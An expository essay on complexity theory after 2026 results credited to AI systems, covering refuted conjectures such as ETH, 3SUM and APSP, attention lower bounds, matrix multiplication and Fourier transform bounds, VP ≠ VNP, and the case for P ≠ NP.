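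The rows for Anthropic's algorithm compare it with the best older methods. The rows for OpenAI's algorithm give the sizes at which, by Szeider's calculation, it stops being an exhaustive search. It beats the best older methods only at even larger sizes.

Improving the constants will not make Anthropic's approach practical. Majdoddin proved that, in a simplified cost model, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's offers any gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside this class, but its constant is 100 to 10,000 times too large. Both are galactic algorithms, and a useful algorithm would need a new idea.

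### What became of the results that assumed ETH

The refutation invalidated the proof of every lower bound that assumed ETH or SETH, and some of those bounds are now known to be false. The independent set problem translates into 3-SAT efficiently enough that it now has a subexponential algorithm too. So does vertex cover, which asks for a small set of points that touches every link in a network.

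Cluster editing took more work. The problem is to add or delete at most k links in a network so that it splits into separate groups, with every two members of a group linked and no links between groups. Cao and Chen had conjectured that it has an algorithm whose running time is subexponential in k, but other researchers concluded from ETH that the conjecture was false. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now proves that Cao and Chen were right.

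Other consequences of ETH may still be true. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems whose solutions must be connected. The natural way to express connectedness in a formula uses on the order of n log n variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new bound is about n × √log n × log log n, which is more than n, so the algorithm gives no improvement.

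Subset sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, and the travelling salesman problem are also unaffected. Fortnow and Gasarch point out that their best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2ⁿ steps, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A natural formula for a tour has a variable for each combination of a city and a position, or 10,000 variables for 100 cities. To match Bellman's 2ⁿ method, a 3-SAT algorithm would need an exponent of about 1% of the number of variables. As the number of cities grows, the required percentage falls much faster than the new algorithm's does, so the new algorithm never becomes as fast as Bellman's.

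Getting subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP this way would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Fortnow and Gasarch write that the new algorithm does not come close. P versus NP is still open, so theorems that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

Faster algorithms can also help prove lower bounds. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) uses the new counting methods to derive limits on what certain kinds of circuit can compute.

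### The 3SUM and APSP conjectures

Two other well-known conjectures were refuted in the same month. The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and theorists conjectured that no algorithm takes n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The second concerns all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, and the conjecture was that no algorithm takes n^(3−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0.

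Claude found an algorithm that refutes both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and extended it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Their version takes n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP when the numbers are whole and not too large. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

The refutation used reductions that researchers had developed as evidence of hardness. Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to the problem of finding which links belong to a triangle in a network with relatively few links. Theorists had concluded from this that the triangle problem must be hard. Claude found a faster algorithm for a lopsided version of it, in which one of three groups of points is much smaller than the other two, and the reductions turned this into faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. The algorithm adapts Don Coppersmith's 1982 matrix multiplication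 method, skipping operations that affect only unneeded entries of the result.

The gains are tiny. For a million numbers, n² is about 1.1% larger than n^1.9992, and n must reach 2¹²⁵⁰ before the number of steps halves. Even this assumes the new algorithm has no extra constant factor.

Unconditional lower bounds for restricted methods still hold. For example, a 3SUM algorithm that uses its n input numbers only to test the signs of simple sums of three numbers at a time needs on the order of n² tests. The new algorithm avoids this bound by using the numbers in other ways, just as Gaussian elimination avoids the statistical-query bound for parity.

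Other results soon followed. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) found a different subquadratic algorithm for 3SUM and refuted the corresponding conjecture about sums of k numbers for every odd k. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* reports that theorists also refuted standard conjectures about finding groups of k points that are all linked to one another.

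### Replacement conjectures

In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he believed all three conjectures. His main reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success. He saw further support for P ≠ NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP, and he knew of nothing similar for the other three. That difference turned out to matter, though how strongly the argument supports P ≠ NP is a separate question.

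Gasarch suggests replacing the conjectures with weaker ones:

- No algorithm solves 3SUM in n^(1.5−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0.
- No algorithm solves APSP in roughly n^2.5 steps.
- For some constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps.

He is not very confident in them, and jokes that the one for 3SUM will last until AI finds an algorithm with exponent 1.499999.

Brunner and colleagues prefer a stronger replacement for ETH, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. They proved it equivalent to the statement that 3-SAT has no algorithm taking 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of n. At n = 2²⁵⁶, an exponent of n^0.9 would be about 50 million times smaller than n, whereas the exponent in the new bound,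 with its constant set to 1, would be n/2.

Most of the old lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis in a slightly weaker form. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a problem of size at most about s^b, the hypothesis rules out solving that problem in 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps on inputs of size N. The table shows some running times that each hypothesis rules out, ignoring polynomial factors. The notation o(n) means any function that grows more slowly than n.

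| Problem | Ruled out by ETH | Ruled out by the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Independent set on n points | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Tour of a planar network with n points | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Shortest tour of n points in three-dimensional space | 2^o(n^(2/3)) | 2^(n^(2/3−ε)) |
| Choosing one point from each of k rows of k so that all are linked | 2^o(k log k) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

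Brunner and colleagues contrast these results with a *WIRED* headline that said AI had made decades of research "irrelevant". They have a good case, since the reductions are still correct and most of the bounds barely change. But the original bound in the last row is lost, because the new hypothesis is too weak to establish logarithmic factors in the exponent. Szeider has proposed a separate conjecture to restore that bound. Whether many algorithms are exactly optimal is also an open question again, as *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes.

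Learning theorists also need assumptions to replace the hypothesis, and Xiaoyu Li has proposed a family of them, which Brunner and colleagues describe. For a given constant c, the assumption is that no randomized algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L/(log L)^c) steps. The October algorithms refute every version with c below 1/2, and the others are still open.

Theorists disagree about whether the Satisfiability Hypothesis is a reasonable assumption. Majdoddin proved that one natural family of methods like Anthropic's can never achieve a running time of 2^(n^(1−ε)), which is some evidence that current techniques cannot refute the hypothesis. But the proof doesn't apply to other kinds of methods, and the remaining evidence is again that nobody has found a faster algorithm.

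Brunner and colleagues have therefore planned for its failure. They would instead assume that the exponent grows at least as fast as some smaller fixed power of n, much as Gasarch proposed. If that assumption also failed, P and NP could still differ. For example, an algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps would refute all these replacements for ETH without running in polynomial time.

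## Must attention and matrix multiplication cost as much as they do?

The refutation of SETH left some lower bounds for attention unproven. Attention is the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Large neural networks spend most of their computation on attention and matrix multiplication, so a much faster algorithm for either could greatly reduce the computation needed to train and run them. Theorists now know the best possible growth rate for matrix multiplication, at least for algorithms that use only arithmetic, but the best possible rate for attention still depends on an open conjecture.

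### Why attention takes about n² steps

A language model splits a text into n tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes three vectors of d numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then multiplies the token's query with every key, entry by entry, adds up the results to get a score for each key, and uses the scores to average the values:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ e^(qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ e^(qᵢ·kⱼ).

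The exponentials give most of the weight to the keys that match best. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million query–key pairs, and a text of a million tokens has a trillion. The model repeats the calculation in every layer.

A transformer also multiplies each token's vector by large weight matrices. For a text of n tokens, a standard layer with vectors of D numbers does about 12nD² of these multiplications, against about 2n²D for attention. The two are equal at n = 6D, or 60,000 tokens if D is 10,000, so attention accounts for most of the multiplications only in long texts.

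Nothing in the formula obviously requires n² steps, since the input and output contain only about nd numbers each. If all the scores are small, there is a shortcut. For small x, eˣ is close to 1 + x, so the top of the fraction is approximately

Σⱼ vⱼ + Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ.

The query factors out of the second sum, so the model can add up the products of keys and values once and reuse the total for every query. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to n. Larger scores require more terms of the series for eˣ, which quickly increases the number of totals to store.

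In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song found where this shortcut stops working. They considered vectors with about log n entries, divided the scores by the vector length, and allowed only a tiny error. If the entries stay well below √log n, an algorithm can finish in n^(1+o(1)) steps, which is almost linear. If the entries can reach a certain multiple of √log n, then, assuming SETH, no algorithm can finish in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0. Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues had already shown in 2022, under the same assumption, that attention takes quadratic time, even when some error is allowed and for several variants of the formula.

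### The reduction from orthogonal vectors

These proofs start from the orthogonal vectors problem. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) defines it as deciding, given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, whether some vector in the first list is orthogonal to one in the second. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2−ε) steps when the vectors have c log n entries.

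SETH implies this conjecture because satisfiability reduces to orthogonal vectors. The reduction splits a formula's variables into two halves and lists every way of setting each half. Each setting becomes a vector whose entry for each clause is 0 if the setting satisfies that clause and 1 if it does not. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal.

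In the three-clause example from the first section, setting p₁ to true satisfies every clause except the second, so its vector is (0, 1, 0). Setting both p₂ and p₃ to true gives (0, 0, 1). These vectors are orthogonal, so setting all three variables to true satisfies the formula. Of the eight pairs of settings, five are orthogonal, matching the formula's five solutions. With N variables, each list has 2^(N/2) vectors. An algorithm that took n^1.9 steps for orthogonal vectors would therefore solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N) steps for every clause length, which would contradict SETH.

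A simple reduction from orthogonal vectors to attention works as follows:

1. Multiply each vector in the first list by −2 ln n and use the results as queries.
2. Use the second list as keys, each with the value 1.
3. Add one more key that consists only of zeros and has the value 0.

The extra key always has a weight of 1, and so does any key orthogonal to the query. Every other key has a weight of at most 1/n², so their total weight is at most 1/n. A query with an orthogonal partner therefore gets an output of at least 1/2, while a query without one gets at most 1/n, which is a millionth for a million vectors. A fast attention algorithm could tell these cases apart, and so solve the problem, even if its outputs were off by 0.2.

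Alman and Hantao Yu extended the argument in 2024 to models that do not use attention. They considered the task of finding the two least similar documents among n. If each document is represented by a vector recording which words it contains, two documents with no word in common have orthogonal vectors. Alman and Yu proved that a transformer can do this task and that, assuming SETH or the orthogonal vectors conjecture, no model that runs in n^(2−ε) time can.

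### Is the orthogonal vectors conjecture still credible?

The reductions are still valid, so all these bounds hold if the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true. Refuting SETH doesn't refute the conjecture, because the reduction turns satisfiability into orthogonal vectors, not the reverse. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the conjecture remains open and that the October algorithms are not known to give a faster method for the orthogonal vectors problem. The best algorithm for vectors with c log n entries takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, so its advantage over comparing all pairs vanishes as c grows.

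The new 3SUM algorithm did not help either. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list seven problems whose best algorithms had not improved in a long time. Their method gives faster algorithms for five of them, but not for orthogonal vectors or for satisfiability with clauses of any length.

Dürr, Kipouridis and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Algorithms for k-Orthogonal Vectors*, give a method for this problem that takes about 1.16^d × n steps for n vectors with d entries each. For a million vectors, this takes fewer steps than comparing all pairs when d is below about 93, ignoring smaller factors. It does not contradict the conjecture, which allows c to be as large as necessary.

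However, the conjecture has lost much of its support. Besides relying on SETH, theorists had derived a version of the conjecture for longer vectors from the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which says that in networks whose links each join three or more points, finding k points with every possible link among them takes about as long as checking every set of k points. Fischer (2026) refuted this hypothesis in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, using a method found almost entirely by AI. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes replacing SETH with a new hypothesis about a special family of formulas. The new hypothesis implies the quadratic bound for vectors with slightly more than (log n)² entries, but not for the shorter vectors in the usual conjecture.

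The one relevant unconditional result is Chukhin's proof that circuits with a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or" gates need at least n^(2−ε) gates to solve orthogonal vectors, if the vectors have enough entries (some fixed power of log n). Exhaustive search fits in three such layers, so no circuit of this kind can do much better than exhaustive search. But these circuits are poor at arithmetic. They need a huge number of gates even to decide whether a long string has an odd number of ones. The algorithms that overturned the other conjectures in October relied on adding and subtracting large sums, and the theorem does little to rule out methods like that.

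The main evidence left is that nobody has found a faster algorithm, but nobody had found one for 3SUM either until October. A refutation might still make little practical difference. For example, Fischer's algorithm for the smallest hyperclique case takes n^3.99999 steps instead of n^4, which saves about 0.01% when n is a million.

### Cheaper attention in practice

Engineers need attention only at particular sizes, and the bounds leave them several options. One is to keep d, the number of entries in each vector, small. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is nearly linear when d is two or three and grows roughly as n^(4/3) when d is four or five. The general exponent is 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1). For a model with d = 128, the exponent is about 1.97, which at a million tokens would mean about a third fewer steps than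 n², before counting hidden factors that grow with d. Huang and Chen also note that, if the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true, the exponent must approach 2 whenever d grows with n, however slowly.

Another option is to replace attention with a method that needs less computation. Linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba process the text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, much like the reusable totals above. Their computation grows in proportion to n, but the fixed size sets an unconditional limit on how much information they can store. A summary of one million 16-bit numbers holds 16 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, so the summary cannot record even a million random tokens exactly. Real text is far more predictable, but a model may still need to recall an arbitrary name or number from much earlier.

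Hybrid models therefore keep some full attention. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, released in October 2025, uses linear attention in three of every four layers. Moonshot reported that it outperformed full attention in like-for-like comparisons and generated text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context. DeepSeek's V3.2, also from 2025, applies full attention to only 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. It chooses them with a lightweight scoring step that still compares every pair of tokens.

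Both designs still have a quadratic part, but it is much smaller. Keeping full attention in a quarter of the layers cuts that part by a factor of four, so the text can be twice as long for the same amount of computation. Such savings don't conflict with the lower bounds, which ignore constant factors. A model can also do well on ordinary text without being able to find an orthogonal pair among a million arbitrary vectors.

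### Matrix multiplication, from 3 to 2.25

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps because each of the n² entries in the product needs n multiplications. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the smallest power of n that methods can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It cannot be below 2, because any method must write out n² entries.

Volker Strassen found the first improvement in 1969. When each matrix is split into four blocks, the schoolbook method needs eight products of blocks. Strassen's method needs only seven, but more additions, and it can be applied again to each smaller product. For n = 1,024, ten rounds reduce the number of multiplications from 8¹⁰, or 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, or 282 million. The number of multiplications grows as n to the power log₂7, about 2.807.

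Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) traces the later records. The last column of this table gives n^ω for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

| Date | Found by | Exponent | Steps for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | Schoolbook method | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 | 170 billion |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 | 3.2 billion |
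| 2024 | Alman, Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 2.371339 | 3.1 billion |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind's AI-based optimizer | 2.371177 | 3.1 billion |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 1 billion |

OpenAI's first proof of the 2.25 bound covered matrices of complex numbers and did not construct an algorithm. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extends the bound to every field, meaning any number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs an explicit algorithm.

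Pass starts with polynomials. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, …, P_(c+1). Pass multiplies A by the c combinations Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁ instead, then shifts the results by powers of z and adds them. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

A·P₁ − z^c·A·P_(c+1).

If c is large enough, these two products have no power of z in common, so the algorithm can read off both and then work out the others. There is also a gap between them, where Pass fits the middle part of one more product. In total, c multiplications give c + 2 results, a gain of 1 + 2/c, while the polynomials become longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/c. Pass repeats this in many variables and converts it into a method for matrices. The exponent can then be anything above

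(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

At c = 10 this is about 2.367, already better than the August record. At c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 9/4.

For n = 10,000, the exponents suggest a 1,000-fold gain over the schoolbook method, from 10¹² steps to 10⁹. No one will see this gain in practice, because Pass's algorithm is galactic, meaning that it is faster only for matrices too large to use. An algorithm that takes C × n^2.25 steps beats one that takes n³ only when n^0.75 is larger than C, so at n = 10,000, C has to be below 1,000. Pass describes the constants as "enormous". Even if C were only a million, the matrices would have to be more than 100 million entries wide for the algorithm to be faster, and storing one of them at two bytes per entry would take at least 20 million gigabytes.

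Even Strassen's method brings little benefit to neural networks, partly because modern chips are better suited to the schoolbook method. One round saves at most an eighth of the multiplications, but the extra additions require moving large blocks of data in and out of memory and can magnify rounding errors when the numbers have few digits.

### The proof that 2.25 is optimal

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, not 2 as many theorists had expected. The best earlier lower bounds were only constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², and so did not raise the exponent above 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Aaronson had not expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ (2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

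The theorem covers arithmetic circuits, which combine the matrix entries by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Any such circuit that multiplies two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. This holds over every field and for every n ≥ 2. OpenAI also verified the exponent in Lean for circuits without division.

The proof assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4. Such an algorithm could be used repeatedly to shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so the algorithm cannot exist. The value 9/4 comes from a measure of shared information that behaves like distance, with matrix multiplication as a triangle between three points. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* explains that the critical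 case puts these points at the ends of a tripod with arms of length 1. The three distances between the ends add up to 6, one bit shared by all three points measures 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4.

For n = 10,000, the bound is 500 million multiplications or divisions, while the schoolbook method uses a trillion. The theorem rules out a better exponent, but it still leaves room for a practical algorithm that uses up to 2,000 times fewer of these operations.

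It also applies only to arithmetic circuits. Gasarch notes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that nobody has proved a similar bound for Boolean circuits, which work on the individual bits of the numbers, though he expects that it holds for them too. This matters for AI because neural networks often use numbers of only 8 or 16 bits. The theorem doesn't cover approximate products, which neural networks can tolerate, or skipping some of the multiplications, as some models do when they use only part of their weights for each token.

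Theorists had proved a lower bound of about n⁴ steps on the smallest case of the hyperclique problem for methods that combine the data in one fixed order. Fischer's algorithm avoided this bound by splitting the calculation into parts and using whichever of two orders takes fewer steps for each. Arithmetic circuits are a much broader model than these fixed-order methods, since they may combine the entries in any order and reuse any intermediate result. All the algorithms in the table above are arithmetic circuits.

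### The Fourier transform

On the same day, OpenAI settled a similar question about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. The fast Fourier transform has handled N samples in about N log N steps since the 1960s. Aaronson reports that OpenAI proved the minimum to be N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)) linear gates, each of which computes a weighted sum of earlier values. The result includes a faster method and a proof that no circuit of such gates can do much better. For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the gain would be less than fivefold even ignoring constant factors.

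AI systems found faster algorithms and the first matching lower bounds for both problems within about two months. The breakthrough objection was correct before then, but the lower bounds now rule out further improvement in either growth rate within these models.

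## How strong are the grounds for believing that P is not NP?

The new lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform apply only to circuits that do arithmetic. Nobody has proved anything comparable for ordinary programs and NP-hard problems. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow suggests trying to prove something far easier than P ≠ NP, that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm, and predicts that anyone who tries will fail even at that. The Ingenia theorem and the NP-hardness results for training networks therefore have to assume that P ≠ NP, or the slightly stronger statement about BPP. The evidence for that assumption is indirect, and some of it changed in 2026.

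### Aaronson's case

Aaronson's 2014 post *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* is the best-known informal defence of P ≠ NP. He was answering the physicist Luboš Motl, who argued that there is no partial evidence in discrete mathematics, so without a proof neither answer is more likely. Yet Motl gave the Riemann hypothesis a 99.9% chance of being true. Aaronson replied that the Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which are as discrete as anything in computer science, and put the chance that P ≠ NP closer to 99% than to 50%.

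One reason to believe that P is not NP is that, in half a century, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Researchers have proved that tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, from airline scheduling to winning at Super Mario Bros., and have found polynomial-time algorithms for tens of thousands of others. A single problem in both groups would prove P = NP.

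Aaronson gives more weight to the near misses, in which an algorithm and a hardness proof come close to jointly proving P = NP. Suppose a region has 1,000 towns, each possible fire station would serve some of them, and ten well-chosen stations would serve them all. A simple method repeatedly picks the station that serves the most towns not yet served. Since ten stations can serve every town, each pick serves at least a tenth of the towns still left, and after 70 picks none remain. In general, this method uses at most about ln n times as many stations as necessary, where n is the number of towns. Theorists later proved that guaranteeing at most (1 − ε) ln n times the minimum, for any fixed ε > 0, is NP-hard. If they had proved hardness for a factor slightly above ln n, or if the algorithm had achieved a factor slightly below it, the two results together would have proved P = NP.

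A result from October 2026 adds to the evidence that P is not NP. The Max Cut problem asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links between the groups as possible. An algorithm from the 1990s uses semidefinite programming to get at least 87.8% of the maximum in every case. For decades, theorists could prove only that getting more than about 94% is NP-hard. The Unique Games Conjecture implied that getting more than 87.8% is NP-hard, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the conjecture. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, quoted by Aaronson in *Shtetl-Optimized*, notes that OpenAI also proved the hardness of Max Cut directly. The hardness threshold thus fell by about six percentage points to the level the algorithm guarantees, but not below it, which would have meant that P equals NP.

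Part of this match between the thresholds for algorithms and for hardness results has a more ordinary explanation. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra showed how to turn any input on which semidefinite programming does badly into a hardness proof that assumes the Unique Games Conjecture. For Max Cut and many similar problems, theorists can thus build the hardness result from the inputs on which the algorithm does badly, so the two thresholds would meet whether or not P equals NP. Anyone who found an algorithm that beat the hardness threshold would also have proved P = NP, and if P = NP only because of some immensely complicated algorithm, short arguments wouldn't beat the threshold either. The match is therefore good evidence against a simple algorithm for NP-hard problems but much weaker evidence against a complicated one.

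Aaronson also described coincidences in running times. He, Russell Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz studied free games, in which a referee puts independent random questions to two players who cannot communicate. The researchers found an algorithm that estimates the players' best chance of winning in about N^(log N) steps for a game of size N. They also translated 3-SAT on n variables into a game of size about 2^√n. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the game has size 2¹⁰⁰ and the algorithm takes (2¹⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, the same as trying every assignment. An algorithm that took N^(log log N) steps would need only about 2⁶⁶⁴. The proofs of the two results are unrelated, but combining the results just fails to beat exhaustive search.

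Aaronson thought such coincidences strongly suggested that 3-SAT takes exponential time. He asked why, if it didn't, the algorithms and reductions had never revealed this. The refutation of ETH showed that 3-SAT does not take exponential time. The coincidences still supported the claim that it takes almost exponential time, since the new algorithms save far less than the 2⁶⁶⁴ in the example would have, but Aaronson inferred slightly more than that. The fence argument relies on the same kind of inference, so this failure should lower our confidence in it somewhat.

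Nobody has found a fast algorithm for NP-hard problems, and nobody has proved that none exists. The remaining argument is that the first failure is stronger evidence for P ≠ NP than the second is against it. Aaronson argues that the missing proof tells us little, because lower bounds are hard to prove in general and theorists understand why their present tools fail. He also knew of no result that would have proved P ≠ NP if its numbers had been slightly better. His argument explains why P ≠ NP might be true but unproved, but the case for it then depends mostly on the failure to find a fast algorithm.

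### What a long search can show

How much we can infer from a failed search depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Suppose someone starts out thinking that P = NP and P ≠ NP are equally likely. If researchers would have had a 95% chance of finding a fast algorithm by now, had one existed, their failure raises the probability of P ≠ NP from 50% to 95%. If the chance was only 10%, their failure raises it to 53%.

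The failure to find a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem is evidence for P ≠ NP, because these problems come from many fields, people have attacked them with many different methods, and a single success would have proved P = NP. But people look for algorithms they can understand, and a polynomial-time algorithm need not make sense to anyone. Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. One could compute the network's eigenvalues and answer yes if the pth and qth differ by more than 1/k for some primes p and q. This doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every strange procedure of this sort. The AI-found algorithms of October 2026 also show that decades of human failure can end within weeks, although none of them solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

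Lipton has long argued for keeping an open mind about P and NP, partly because theorists have guessed wrong before. Donald Knuth, whose books on algorithms are standard works, went further in a 2014 interview, saying that P probably equals NP but that a proof would almost certainly not provide a usable algorithm. P = NP requires only that, for some fixed number M, an algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in n^M steps, where n is the size of the input. M could be unimaginably large, and Knuth finds it hard to believe that none of the vast number of algorithms with such running times would work.

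The number of candidate algorithms is a poor reason to expect that one will succeed. The same argument would suggest that polynomial-time algorithms exist for problems that Hartmanis and Stearns proved have none. Knuth is right, however, that an algorithm can exist without being useful, as with the galactic algorithms for network problems and 3-SAT.

If P = NP, we already have a polynomial-time method for finding solutions, which Leonid Levin described in 1973. It runs every possible program in parallel, gives shorter programs more time, and checks each proposed solution. If some 1,000-bit program finds a solution to every satisfiable formula in n³ steps, Levin's method takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n³ steps, which is polynomial but far too slow to be useful.

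### What VP ≠ VNP says

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved a lower bound for the permanent that settled an arithmetic version of the question, posed by Leslie Valiant in 1979, of whether VP equals VNP. Both classes are defined using arithmetic circuits, which only add and multiply. VP contains the families of polynomials with polynomial-size circuits, polynomially many variables and polynomial degree. VNP contains the sums of such polynomials over all settings of some extra variables to 0 or 1. Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether any setting passes a test, while evaluating a polynomial in VNP means adding up a quantity over all settings.

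The standard examples are the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, both are sums of n! products that take one entry from every row and column, but some products in the determinant have minus signs. These allow so much cancellation that the determinant is in VP. Valiant proved that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, where it equals the determinant. So VP ≠ VNP exactly if the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits.

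Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound. Any circuit for the n-by-n permanent has size at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c > 0. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and that the best known circuits have size about 2ⁿ. The lower bound grows faster than any polynomial, but only just. With c = 1, it is about 2.9 million for n = 1,000, where 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. It overtakes n³ at n = 2²⁷ and n¹⁰ only at n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

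Lowengrub (2026) explains in *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* that a fact about networks underlies the proof. Any network defines a polynomial. Each link can have one of q colours, and each point has a separate variable for every combination of colours on its links. A colouring of the whole network therefore selects one variable at each point. The polynomial is the sum, over all colourings, of the products of the selected variables. For a triangle, it equals the sum of the diagonal entries in the product of three q-by-q matrices. Larger networks give more complicated polynomials.

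The circuit size needed for these polynomials depends on how hard the network is to cut in two. Let β be the smallest number of links one must cut to split the points into two parts, each with at least a third of them. The key theorem is that, for any fixed network, the circuit size grows at least as fast as q^(√β/2). Splitting a 10,000-by-10,000 grid means cutting 10,000 links, so its circuit size grows at least as fast as q⁵⁰. The number of variables grows only as q⁴, because no point in a grid has more than four links. Larger grids raise the exponent for circuit size without limit, while the exponent for the number of variables stays at 4. So no fixed power of the number of variables bounds the circuit size for all grids, although the polynomials are in VNP.

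### Why P versus NP is still open

These circuits cannot read the digits of a number, as ordinary programs can, and they may be much weaker as a result. A hard problem about logic can also have an easy counterpart in arithmetic. Fortnow's example is deciding whether a formula like those in 3-SAT is ever true, which is NP-complete. The arithmetic counterpart is to decide whether a circuit in VP computes anything other than zero, and a computer can do that by trying random numbers. If the polynomial has degree 100 and is not zero everywhere, the chance that random whole numbers from 1 to a million make it zero is at most 1 in 10,000.

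The direct translation of VP ≠ VNP into logic is that circuits with few layers cannot count the solutions of NP problems, which is harder than deciding whether a solution exists. This is weaker than the statement that NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits, and VP ≠ VNP does not imply even this weaker statement.

The result does rule out one way P could have come close to equalling NP. Peter Bürgisser proved in 2000 that, assuming a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis, if VP equalled VNP, every NP problem would have polynomial-size logical circuits. Many experts had therefore regarded VP ≠ VNP as a necessary step, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

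Theorists know why several natural approaches to the next step fail. The oldest approach is to simulate all fast programs and construct a problem on which each of them makes a mistake. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined computers that can consult an oracle, a device that answers one fixed type of question in a single step. They showed that P equals NP with some oracles but not with others. An argument that relies only on simulation works equally well with any oracle, so it cannot settle the question. Theorists call this the relativization barrier.

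Another obstacle, the natural proofs barrier, comes from cryptography. Many proofs that a function needs a large circuit rely on a property that most functions have but no function with a small circuit has. If a computer can quickly check for the property, it can also distinguish the output of a good cipher from random bits. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich concluded in the 1990s that such proofs cannot separate P from NP if strong ciphers exist. Aaronson thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid this barrier because they end with a construction that defeats every small circuit, rather than a test that applies to most functions.

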